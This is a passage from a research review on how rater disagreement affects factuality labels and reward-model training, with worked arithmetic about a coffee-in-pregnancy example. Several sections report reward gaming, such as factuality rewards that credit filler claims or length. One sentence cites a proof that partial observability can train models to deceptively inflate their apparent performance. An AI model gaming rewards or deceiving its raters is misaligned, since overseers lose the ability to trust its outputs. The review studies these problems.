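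Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by consistency instead. Their program first fits the Community Notes formula, then measures how far each rater's votes fall from the formula's predictions. The rater's weight is 1 divided by the average squared distance, so a rater whose votes typically miss by 0.1 gets nine times the weight of one whose votes typically miss by 0.3. A rater who always disagrees with the majority can still have a high weight, because the formula already accounts for viewpoint.

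With these weights, the program predicted the following week's ratings with a mean error 5.7% lower and a median error 28% lower than before. But this test measured how well the program predicted ratings, not whether the notes were true. A partisan who rejects every note from the other side is easy to predict and so would get a high weight.

Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025), in *ARTICLE*, also look for consistency, but they use the content of the items. They show a language model ten of a person's labels and ask it to predict the rest. If the predictions are poor, they treat the person as inconsistent and remove all of that person's labels. One rater they identified this way had labelled a harmless comment about former students offensive and one containing a racial slur inoffensive.

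The researchers compared the results with CrowdTruth, a method that scores raters by their agreement with others. In one of the two datasets, the two methods' lists of poor raters overlapped by only 0.16 to 0.20, on a scale where 1 means identical lists, so disagreeing with others is evidently different from being inconsistent. A model also predicted the majority label within each political group better after the inconsistent raters were removed than after CrowdTruth's removals. Some of that advantage is built in, since the inconsistency method removes raters because a model predicts their labels poorly.

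Both datasets were about offensive language, where people can sincerely disagree without anyone being wrong. Dutta and colleagues admit that their method can't reliably distinguish justified disagreement from real inconsistency. A rater may have good reasons to trust a website on one subject but not on another, and a model given only ten examples could misclassify this as carelessness.

Cook, Grimshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection*, weight raters of factual claims about the war in Ukraine by how well they agree with others and with themselves when they label the same item again. Combining the two measures gave the best results in training a program to detect misinformation. This weighting would still favour a rater who consistently repeats a popular mistake over one who consistently corrects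 it. A rater who always believes KidsHealth and one who never does could be equally consistent. To find out which is right, a project would need some health claims whose answers it had established in another way.

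## Which labelling procedures reduce disagreement, and do they make labels more accurate?

Jain and colleagues tested whether changing how people and a model rater worked made their labels more accurate. They compared the labels with a reference label for each of 1,918 sentences. Google DeepMind published the trial in October 2025 and later revised it. The trial didn't measure agreement between raters, so it can't show whether any procedure reduced disagreement.

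### Sharing the work between people and a model

The model rater, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, chose quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted attempts. The most common verdict among the remaining attempts became the model's label, and the share of those attempts with that verdict became its confidence. For example, if 18 of 30 usable attempts had the verdict "accurate", the label was "accurate" with 60% confidence.

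| Who gave the labels | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One ordinary rater, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of ordinary raters | 80.6% |
| The model | 87.7% |
| The model, with people deciding the 280 sentences it was least sure of | 89.3% |
| The same division, with people also seeing the model's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

The model was more accurate than people overall but less accurate when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. The majority vote was therefore right on about 30 more of these sentences, which accounts for the whole rise from 87.7% to 89.3%.

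The researchers chose the 62% threshold after seeing which values worked best on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones. The model rater is also old, and people might do better than a current model on far fewer sentences.

The further rise to 91.3% came from the later round, in which raters saw the model's evidence and their majority vote reached 84.5%. Anyone from the earlier rounds could take part, so practice may explain some of this improvement. In a fairer comparison, which used separate groups of raters over the same few days, individual raters were right 73.3% of the time with the search results and quotations, and 67.3% without them.

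### Why the model's verdict didn't help

Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help, each with a different group of raters. The table shows how accurate individual raters were on the 280 sentences. The 45% was calculated from the other two figures in its row.

| What raters saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
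| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

Raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdict tended to adopt the verdict, which the researchers call over-reliance. This made their labels more accurate when the verdict was right, but the verdict was wrong for about four in ten of these sentences, and the losses cancelled most of the gains. Raters who see quotations without a verdict have to draw their own conclusions, and a quotation can be sound even if the model misread it.

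When the model was wrong, showing its verdict alone reduced accuracy less, and the drop was not statistically significant. The drop was significant when the verdict came with either the model's reasoning or its confidence score. Reasoning or a confidence score probably makes a verdict look better supported than it is.

Every kind of help made raters slower, so they weren't using the model's verdict just to finish sooner. They had also read several warnings that the model could be wrong. In another experiment, raters still followed wrong verdicts even though they could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their labels right.

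The researchers also tried a kind of debate, in which raters saw one output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was inaccurate. Raters no longer did worse when the model was wrong, but they didn't do better when it was right. Their overall accuracy was 64.9%, not significantly different from their accuracy without help. The debate had twice as much text as any other kind of help, so raters may have ignored it. The model also had not been trained to argue both sides, and a better debate might have worked.

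In a later round, individual raters without help averaged 82.7% accuracy on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. On the 280 sentences, search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters everything, including the verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. Jain and colleagues think raters had improved by doing this and similar tasks, though weaker raters may also have dropped out.

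The majority vote reached 85.8% in the later round, but the paper gives two figures for the first round, 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in an appendix. The improvement was therefore either about five percentage points or about one.

### What counted as a correct label

The three trained raters who produced the reference labels could only call a sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the scoring counted an ordinary rater's "disputed" or "unsupported" as "inaccurate". A rater who called the coffee sentence disputed would be scored as right if the trained raters had mostly called it inaccurate, and wrong if they had mostly called it accurate. Either way, the score would not show whether the claim really was disputed.

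The model didn't give "disputed" or "unsupported" as its overall verdict on any of the 1,918 sentences, and the scoring didn't penalise it for that. A procedure could therefore score 91.3% on this test without recognising any genuine disputes.

The trained raters also had to decide for themselves which evidence was reputable, so if they were wrong and an ordinary rater was right, the scoring would mark the ordinary rater wrong. The paper doesn't report how often the three trained raters agreed, and a two-to-one vote counted as much as a unanimous one. The researchers discarded every sentence that any of the three thought had nothing to check, which removed some of the cases where raters are most likely to disagree.

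These problems probably don't explain the gap of more than 12 points between the average rater and the model, since the researchers checked some of the reference labels and found them very accurate. The later gains are less certain because they come from about 30 and then 37 extra sentences, and a few wrong reference labels could matter if they favoured one procedure.

### Splitting an answer into claims

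Raters who judge a long text as a whole may let a small error pass. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, looked for this in four datasets of summaries, which have one human label for each summary and none for its sentences. A summary is supposed to be labelled faithful only if the original document supports every sentence in it, so the labels don't measure whether the summary is true.

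The researchers had five language models label every sentence 1 (supported) or 0 (unsupported), then combined each summary's labels by taking either the lowest or the average. For a summary with two supported sentences and one unsupported, the lowest label is 0 and the average is 0.67. Labels from people who followed the strict rule should have matched the lowest label more closely than the average label.

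In two of the datasets, the human labels correlated better with the average label than with the lowest label for all five models. In the other two, they did so for three of the five. Model mistakes could have caused this, since a single mistaken 0 makes the lowest label 0 but changes the average only a little. To test this, the researchers had a person check 492 sentences, and the models' error rates were low enough that mistakes alone shouldn't explain the pattern.

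The study also looked at summaries that people had called faithful but in which every model had flagged something. A person reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged and confirmed that 61 were unsupported. The study therefore measured how accurately people had applied the strict rule, but it didn't test whether they would agree more if they labelled each sentence separately.

SAFE, a program that Google DeepMind released in 2024, uses a language model to split an answer into single facts, rewrite each one so that it makes sense alone and drop any that are irrelevant to the question. The model then searches Google for each remaining fact, five times by default, and decides whether the results support it. The model rater in Jain and colleagues' trial followed similar steps.

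Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested SAFE on 786 facts from biographies written by a language model. Three people with full internet access checked each fact. They agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.77. SAFE matched their majority verdict on 84.5% of the facts. FActScore, an older program that checks facts against a single Wikipedia page, matched it on 70.0%. The researchers' own program, which checks Wikipedia first and searches Google only if Wikipedia doesn't support the fact, matched it on 89.3%.

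All three programs split answers into facts, so they differ mostly in where they look for evidence. The study measured both agreement and accuracy, but it didn't have people judge whole biographies for comparison, so it can't show that splitting improved either. Biographies also contain many dates and job titles, which people can check with little disagreement about sources.

Splitting an answer into facts can introduce mistakes. In *VeriFact* (2025), four people checked 451 facts that SAFE had extracted. They found that 12.7% were incomplete and that SAFE had missed an average of 1.24 facts per answer. An incomplete fact can leave a rater checking a different claim, as when "up to 200 mg of caffeine a day is safe" loses its number.

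People also disagree about where one claim ends and another begins. "The dog was brown and very tall" could be one fact or two. *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (Schmidt, Keim and Dennig, 2025) tested how people and language models split German administrative documents into facts. Agreement varied widely even after the researchers had revised their detailed guidelines several times, though only two people split the same documents, and they had only three in common. How raters split an answer affects its score, because an answer with one false claim is 80% accurate if it is split into five claims and 90% accurate if it is split into ten.

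Splitting claims into parts doesn't always make model raters more accurate. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised a model's F1 score by about 0.06 on one dataset when each part came with its own evidence. Repeating the same evidence for every part made almost no difference on that dataset, and on another dataset splitting lowered the score by about 0.07. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) reports that breaking numerical claims into yes-or-no questions made models less accurate, mainly because some questions were about side issues and distracted the model. Both papers measured accuracy but not disagreement between raters.

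Splitting the coffee sentence would at least show where the raters differ. One part could be "two cups of coffee contain no more than 200 mg of caffeine" and another "200 mg of caffeine a day is safe in pregnancy". The rater who worried about filter coffee would reject only the first, while the rater who took James's review seriously would dispute only the second. They would still disagree, but the people running the project would know that a standard cup size could settle the disagreement about caffeine content but not the one about safety.

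### Asking raters to search

Raters can judge a website by reading it closely or by lateral reading, which means leaving the site to find out what others say about its author or publisher. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, summarise earlier research by Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, who found that journalists read laterally. College students and even history professors concentrated on the page itself, which made their judgements worse. In a related study, two 75-minute lessons improved students' searching and reasoning. These findings concern how well people judged pages and don't show whether they agreed more often.

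Resnick and colleagues tested whether people judge news articles better when the task makes them consider outside evidence. They assigned American crowd workers to one of three procedures. Some only read the article, some also had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found, and some chose from links that the searchers had submitted. For each of 368 articles, 54 people per procedure (18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives) rated how misleading it was on a scale from 1 to 7. Four journalists rated the same articles after doing their own searches.

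| | Article only | Own search | Links from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters (intraclass correlation) | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Correlation between liberals' and conservatives' average ratings | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Correlation between one rater and one journalist | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Raters needed to do as well as one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Raters needed to do as well as three journalists | More than 54 | 15.2 | More than 54 |

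The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between articles rather than between raters. "As well as" means the crowd's average predicted another journalist's ratings equally well.

This study measured both agreement and accuracy, using the journalists' ratings as the reference for accuracy. People who chose from the same links agreed most, but large groups of people who had searched separately came closer to the journalists. Individual raters were about equally accurate either way. The researchers suggest that shared links led to shared mistakes, which neither averaging nor a majority vote can remove. WebGPT's raters were also vulnerable to shared mistakes because they saw only the references the model had chosen.

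Some of the advantage of searching may have come from the study's design. Like the searchers, the journalists searched for themselves. Also, only 28% of the people assigned to search passed the qualifying stage, compared with about 40% in the other two groups, so the searchers who passed may have been unusually diligent.

The journalists may also have been biased. About seven liberals who searched did as well as three journalists, but 18 conservatives who searched did not do as well as two journalists. Resnick and colleagues say they can't tell whether the difference reflects political bias or differences in expertise, or which group was closer to the truth.

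### When searching makes people believe false news

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, found that searching online made people more likely to believe articles that professional fact-checkers had called false or misleading. In five experiments, Americans judged popular news articles, most of them within two or three days of publication. The table shows how much searching changed the share of ratings that called an article true, in percentage points.

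| Experiment | Comparison | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Same people, before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| 3: the same articles, 3 to 6 months later | Same people, before and after | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4: Covid-19 articles | Same people, before and after | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| 5: with a record of people's searches | Separate groups | +10.7 | +15.0 |

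The rises of 2.1 and 3.0 for true articles in the second and fourth experiments were not statistically significant. In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly called a false article false switched to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had believed a false article switched to false.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Resnick and colleagues, who measured how well ratings tracked the journalists' across good and bad articles together. In the first and fifth experiments, searching raised belief in true articles more than in false ones, so people may have become slightly better at telling them apart. In the other three, it raised belief in false articles more than in true ones. Aslett and colleagues didn't report whether searching made people agree more with each other.

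The fifth experiment suggests an explanation. When people copied a false article's headline or web address into Google, their top ten results included at least one unreliable news site 77% of the time, compared with 21% for other queries. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". None of the queries with "famine" alone returned an unreliable site, but 63% of those with "engineered famine" did. Reliable outlets had little reason to use the phrase, so Google mostly found pages that agreed with the article. A rater who searched for the invented Swedish disease by name could have had the same problem, because the search would have led directly to the planted texts.

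Searching raised belief in false articles among people who got unreliable results but not among those who got only very reliable ones. Aslett and colleagues caution that the unreliable results may not have caused this increase, because people weren't randomly assigned their search results. A less careful person might both choose worse queries and believe more false articles.

*Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the searches from that experiment. People who correctly rejected a false article had made more queries (1.82 on average, against 1.53) and used fewer words from the headline. Their later queries also tended to return better sources. Again, this may be because people who were already suspicious searched harder. Prompts designed to encourage better searching had limited effect, although people who read the search results in full seemed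 to write better queries.

A labelling project could tell raters to use their own words and search more than once, but these studies don't show that this would make labels more accurate. More searching doesn't always help language models either. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had two models write reports with different limits on how many times they could use tools such as web search. As the limit rose from 2 uses to 150, the share of citations that supported the model's claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the models still cited pages on the right topic. A model that only has to judge one claim, rather than write a report, might do better with a long search.

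### Specialists and hidden test questions

Specialists should be better at judging evidence in their own field, but they can still miss errors. *DeepFact* recruited PhD-level specialists to check long AI-written reports. Each specialist proposed questions in a field where they had published, then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. They labelled 40 claims per report as supported, inconclusive or contradictory.

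A quarter of the items were hidden test claims with known answers. The researchers made most of these by inserting an error into a real sentence, such as reversing cause and effect or dropping an important qualification, so they had reference labels without having to settle a scientific question. The rest were narrow, true statements that the cited source clearly supported.

The specialists were right on only 60.8% of the test claims, although they knew there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. Four in five test claims contained errors. If the scoring only separated supported claims from unsupported ones, a person who rejected everything would have scored 80%, and the specialists must have missed at least 24% of the planted errors. They probably missed more, because that figure assumes they wrongly rejected every true claim.

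The researchers measured accuracy but not agreement, because they considered it impractical to find several specialists for each narrow topic. The test was also demanding, since checking a single claim in such a report can take hours. These specialists might have done better with fewer claims.

Projects often use test questions, or calibration items, to choose raters as well as to measure their accuracy. As with GopherCite's raters, choosing people this way can't correct mistakes in the researchers' own answers. Planted errors avoid this problem because the researchers know what they changed. But planted errors only test whether a rater notices a mistake, and can't show whether the rater can choose correctly between reputable sources that conflict, as the NHS and James do on caffeine.

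Model raters need checking too. Onweller and colleagues calibrated their model rater by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand. A check of that size can reveal a badly written instruction, but it is too small to measure accuracy precisely. If 90 of 100 verdicts were right, the margin of error would be about six percentage points.

### Settling disagreements one at a time

Adjudication means having someone review conflicting labels and decide between them. *DeepFact* tested a version in which a model that disagreed with a specialist's label had to submit its own verdict with evidence. A specialist then compared this evidence with the reasons for the existing label and kept the better-supported verdict. After four rounds with increasingly capable models, accuracy on the hidden test claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9%.

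This seems to conflict with the trial by Jain and colleagues, in which a model's verdict and reasoning misled people. But the *DeepFact* specialists knew the subject, had first labelled the claims themselves, and already had an argument to weigh against the model's. Another possible explanation is that the models were right more often, in which case even specialists who accepted every challenge would have improved. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to include some persuasive but wrong challenges and count how many the specialists accepted.

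The specialists also looked at the same claims several times, which may explain some of the improvement. A fair comparison would give other specialists the same extra time without a model's help.

Adjudication is expensive, so projects usually limit it to suspicious labels. *Verifying the Verifiers* used language models to narrow 1,749 examples to 344, about one in five, for people to review. The reviewers looked for wrong labels and debatable cases, and another round of checking dealt with possible errors by the reviewers. This saves a lot of work, but it can miss a wrong label if the models make the same mistake as the original rater.

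## What does a model learn from labels on which raters disagreed?

Suppose 100 raters compare two chatbot answers about drinking coffee during pregnancy. Answer A says a cup or two a day is safe, and answer B says no amount is known to be safe. Sixty raters prefer A, and 40 prefer B. A company could train a reward model on these choices and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The chatbot might then give answer A 98% of the time, and its users would have no way of knowing that 40 raters had preferred B.

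### From a 60:40 split to a score

Reward models typically use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns comparisons into scores. As *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) sets it out, the probability that a rater prefers A depends on the scores r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The expression on the right is the logistic function of the gap between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows.

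Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. If 60% of them chose A, the best fit is a predicted probability of 0.6, and solving for the gap gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

The gap in scores reflects how the raters split, since a 90:10 vote would have produced a gap of 2.20. But this holds only if the training data include all the votes. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) point out in *Position* that major public preference datasets either use one rater per item or merge several labels into one. If a project replaced the 100 votes with the majority verdict, the data would show A winning every time. A bigger gap would then always fit the data better, so the gap would keep growing until training ended or other examples limited it.

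### How training magnifies the split

The next stage trains the chatbot to maximise

average score − β × KL penalty

*Only Say What You Know* (2026) and *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* both use this objective. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty measures how far the chatbot's probabilities for different answers have moved from the original model's. It discourages the chatbot from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. The number β sets how strong the penalty is, so when β is small, even a slightly higher score can outweigh the penalty for a large change.

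Suppose A and B are the only possible answers and the original model gives each half the time. If p is the share of A after training, the objective is

p × gap − β × [p ln(p / 0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / 0.5)]

This is highest when ln(p / (1 − p)) = gap / β, so the trained model favours A by e^(gap/β) to 1. If the gap is ln 1.5 and β is 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1.

| Raters' split | Score gap | Odds of A with β = 1 | Odds of A with β = 0.1 |
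|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 55:45 | 0.20 | 1.2 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 60:40 | 0.41 | 1.5 to 1 | 58 to 1 |
| 75:25 | 1.10 | 3 to 1 | 59,049 to 1 |

Ideal training would reach these odds, but real training usually stops earlier. The result also depends on the starting odds. A chatbot that originally gave B 100 times as often as A would still give B more often afterwards. Projects rarely have 100 raters for one comparison. The reward model is instead trained on a few labels for each of many similar comparisons, so the arithmetic applies only roughly.

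Some training methods discard the size of the split between raters. *Train for Truth* uses GRPO, which samples several answers to a question, subtracts their average score from each and divides by the standard deviation. If half the sampled answers are A and half are B, their adjusted scores are +1 and −1 whether the gap between their original scores was 0.41 or 4. The version in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* leaves out the division. Neither project trained on raters' choices between answers, but one that did would have to consider whether to divide by the standard deviation.

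If raters prefer answer A to answer B by 60:40, a chatbot that always gave A would satisfy 60% of them, while one that copied their split would satisfy only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Magnifying the split is therefore not a malfunction. But neither answer mentions the disagreement, so a chatbot that nearly always gives A will present a contested claim as settled. An answer that described both positions might do better than either, but only if raters preferred it. Xu and colleagues warn that comparisons tend to favour assertive answers, and cite research which found that training rewards a decisive choice as much when raters disagree as when they agree.

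### What else a reward model absorbs

A Bradley-Terry model compresses many qualities into one score, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes, so a gap of 0.41 contains no information about why the raters split. If the preferred answers in a dataset tend to be detailed or polite, the model may reward detail or politeness even where it is irrelevant. Mistaken labels add to the problem. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports that Bradley-Terry models did better than reward models based on ordinary classifiers when the labels were good, but that the classifiers were more robust as labelling errors increased.

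A reward model can also learn a preference nobody meant to teach it, even from labels that few people would dispute. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using four datasets: TruthfulQA, claims based on Wikipedia, science questions, and 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods written by language models. They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each giving a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic.

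In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. The lean was usually stronger in larger models. Three existing reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, also leaned left.

Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the left lean in models trained on truthfulness data. The first was that the data contained political material. They found such material in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets, and the lean remained after they removed it. The second was that false statements and right-leaning statements were similar in style, for example in using words like "not" more often. They tested this with a simple model that looks only at sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar lean on the 4,000 generated statements, so style may explain that result, but its results on the other three datasets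 had no clear relation to the lean.

Left-leaning statements being true more often does not seem to fully explain the left lean of reward models trained on facts. If it did, the lean should be especially strong on climate change, where scientific evidence bears directly on the dispute, but the extra lean there was small and not statistically significant. The largest extra lean was on labour unions, where people disagree largely about values. On taxes and the death penalty, the lean was weak or reversed.

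The study also can't show that training on truth caused the political lean. Fulay and colleagues don't settle whether other training objectives would produce a stronger or weaker lean, and they suggest that the models may have learned political associations from their original training text. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have made one side's statements sound more factual.

Later work supports the finding about size, though for chatbots rather than reward models. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots' answers to a questionnaire designed for voters with the positions of German parties. The chatbots, especially the larger ones, were closer to left-leaning parties, and the language of the questions affected the results. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that such a lean is unavoidable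 in models trained to follow human values. But it also cites studies in which models leaned left or right depending on the topic or wording, so a model's overall lean wouldn't tell us how it will treat a particular claim.

None of this work tested whether a reward model with a political lean also prefers answers that cite outlets with the same lean. That would be easy to check by changing only the name of the cited outlet.

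### Which sources do search-based rewards accept?

Some projects replace raters' preferences with a model rater that searches for evidence. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a paper from Meta, reports training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward based on VeriScore, an automatic fact-checking program. According to *VERISCORE* (2024), VeriScore, like SAFE, searches Google for each claim in an answer. The model rater receives the titles, links and short excerpts of up to ten results, not the full pages.

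The model rater is told to consider whether each link is "of a trustworthy source", but its instructions don't define "trustworthy". In one worked example, the evidence includes an answer from the question-and-answer site Quora about how Vikings transported animals. VeriScore also uses the claim's own wording as its search query. When people searched for false headlines this way, Google often returned unreliable sites, so VeriScore's searches could return them too.

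*Train for Truth* also took its "reliable documents" from Google. The researchers started with a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models and searched Google for each question's "ground-truth response", apparently the answer in the collection. They kept up to ten pages per question and dropped questions with fewer than three. The model rater's instructions describe these pages as the "factual baseline" and don't mention that some might be less reliable than others. If the answer in the collection said coffee was safe, the search would probably favour pages that said the same.

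The two projects also treat conflicting evidence differently. VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported if search results both support and contradict it, while *Train for Truth* gives the whole answer a 0 for a single contradiction. Suppose an answer makes nine well-supported claims about pregnancy, and the search results include both the NHS advice and James's review. The table shows how the answer would score, depending on how it treats coffee, if the model raters followed their instructions. The middle column uses Meta's formula for factuality, which divides the number of supported claims by one more than the total number of claims.

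| What the answer says about coffee | *Learning to Reason for Factuality* | *Train for Truth* |
|---|---|---|
| A cup or two is safe | 9/11 = 0.82 | 0 |
| Nothing | 9/10 = 0.90 | 1 |
| The NHS allows 200 mg, but James advises none (two claims) | 11/12 = 0.92 | 1 |

Both rewards discourage the unqualified claim, but they give a model little or no incentive to describe the dispute rather than omit it. Meta's full reward adds 0.1 if a model rater prefers the whole answer to one from the original model, so the rater's preference could matter more than the difference between 0.90 and 0.92.

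Models can learn to leave claims out. After training with the *Train for Truth* reward, the larger of two models made 13.6 claims per biography, down from 30.0, while the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). That is a clear improvement for biographies, but on a contested medical question, leaving claims out could produce an accurate answer that omits a disagreement the user would want to know about.

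The reported gains in accuracy also depend on what Google returns. The share of the Meta model's claims that were supported rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, but training and the final test both used VeriScore, although the test used the original version with different models. The researchers acknowledge that they had no human validation and that training might teach the model the "quirks" of its fact-checking system.

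*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found problems with several such rewards when it compared them under the same conditions. Some gave credit for length, format or brevity rather than factuality. The FactGRPO reward rose with the number of filler claims. For every method that gave long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained such claims. KnowRL looked up Wikipedia pages by title, which fails for ordinary questions because they have no title.

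*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* avoids live search by basing its reward on verified facts that the original model could already express. The reward therefore can't teach a model about a dispute that the original model had no information about.

### Dropping or down-weighting disputed items

The simplest remedy is to delete comparisons on which raters disagreed. This could waste many labels, since Xu and colleagues cite an analysis that found some disagreement in more than 30% of the examples in two preference datasets. Users will also still ask unsettled questions, such as those about coffee in pregnancy, and a model trained only on settled ones may answer them in the same confident tone.

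A project can instead keep the disputed items but trust some raters more than others. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Huang, Zong and colleagues estimate each rater's reliability and infer which labels were probably correct. They then give comparisons with strong agreement more weight in training. They report less noise in the training data and better results than widely used methods.

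This should help when disagreement comes from careless raters. But as with the Dawid-Skene method, a specialist who is right when the majority is wrong could lose influence. Small changes in weight can also have large effects. If each of the 40 raters who preferred B counted twice, B would win by 80 to 60. With a β of 0.1, the chatbot would then favour B by about 18 to 1, instead of favouring A by 58 to 1.

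Another option is to improve the labels before training. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) used small models and people with limited time to simulate unreliable supervision. They found that refining the labels mattered more than optimising for preferences. Refining factual labels, however, requires more checking, and someone still has to decide which sources are right.

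### Modelling what raters could know

Raters sometimes disagree because some of them can't judge the answer. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, from a 2024 ICML workshop, adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula for how well each rater's choices probably reflect what that rater values. For example, a rater who wants accurate answers but knows nothing about caffeine may choose the longer of two answers about it. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted models gave more weight to factuality than existing methods did.

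This adjustment requires the project to estimate what raters know, and a wrong estimate can make the model more overconfident. A simple version multiplies the score gap by a number between 0 and 1 for the rater's ability. If that number is 0.5 for everyone, a 60:40 split implies a true gap of 0.81 instead of 0.41, because the formula attributes part of the disagreement to the raters' limited ability. With a β of 0.1, the odds of A rise from 58:1 to about 3,300:1. That would be reasonable if the raters were confused, but badly wrong if they understood the evidence and it was divided.

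Raters may also lack information because the model controls what they see, as when WebGPT chooses its references. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved that when raters see only part of what happened, training can, under certain conditions, produce models that deceptively inflate their performance or take extra steps to impress the raters. Accounting for what raters couldn't see helps in theory, but only in some cases. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* examines when raters' values remain ambiguous even with a model of their beliefs. If raters never saw James's review, we can't tell from their choices what they would have thought of it.

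### Keeping the spread of labels

Xu and colleagues want datasets to include every rater's label, so that a reward model can learn a range of opinions instead of a single score. They argue that disagreement often reflects real differences in people's values, though on factual questions, where a rater can be wrong, more of it may be error.

To use the spread of raters' labels, a model has to learn which items people disagree about. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, presented at the European computational linguistics conference EACL. They asked models to predict what percentage of people would choose a given label when judging hate speech, emotion or which of two chatbot answers was more helpful. They compared DeepSeek-R1 and related reasoning models, which were trained on problems with a single checkable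 answer, with ordinary chat models of the same sizes.

On items where people were most divided, the reasoning models won only 18% of the matched comparisons, and longer reasoning rarely helped. Asking the ordinary models to reason step by step improved their predictions in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself wasn't the problem. In a sample of responses that the researchers read, the reasoning models usually answered as if everyone would apply the labelling guidelines in the same way.

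A model whose confidence matches its accuracy may still be poor at predicting disagreement. If 60% of raters choose a label and the model predicts that label with complete confidence, it predicts the majority correctly but assigns no probability to the labels chosen by the other 40%.

Small models trained on thousands of items with repeated human labels often beat large models, but not at predicting which pairs of chatbot answers people would disagree about. On that task, the small models' predictions had almost no correlation with how much people actually disagreed, and the best large model's correlation was only 0.23. The study didn't include factual claims or judgements of sources, so models might do better or worse on those.

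Keeping the spread adds to costs, as Xu and colleagues accept, because repeated labels are expensive. For factual questions, it also risks false balance, which means presenting a settled matter as open. Suppose 40 of 100 raters believed that the invented Swedish disease was real. A chatbot trained with a β of 1 and equal starting odds would say the disease was real 40% of the time. One trained to describe the raters' split might say that opinion is divided, which would be true of the raters but misleading about the disease. A smaller β would solve the problem here but would hide the real dispute about coffee.

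### Training the model to report the dispute

Xu and colleagues suggest borrowing from courts, which issue one binding ruling but also record the dissenting opinions. A chatbot could similarly give the NHS caffeine limit as its main advice and add that James's review recommends avoiding caffeine altogether. Training a chatbot to do this requires a reward that depends on how the answer handles conflicting sources.

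*EvidenceRL* (2026) rewards a model for making claims that are consistent with the evidence it receives, and *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) rewards search agents partly for grounding their answers in citations. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) argues that citations aren't enough, because they don't show whether sources are independent or whether the answer deals properly with a conflict. Its own reward models assess both with a six-layer decision tree. Training with this reward alone, on fixed search results, raised the average rating in independent judging from 2.83 to 4.19.

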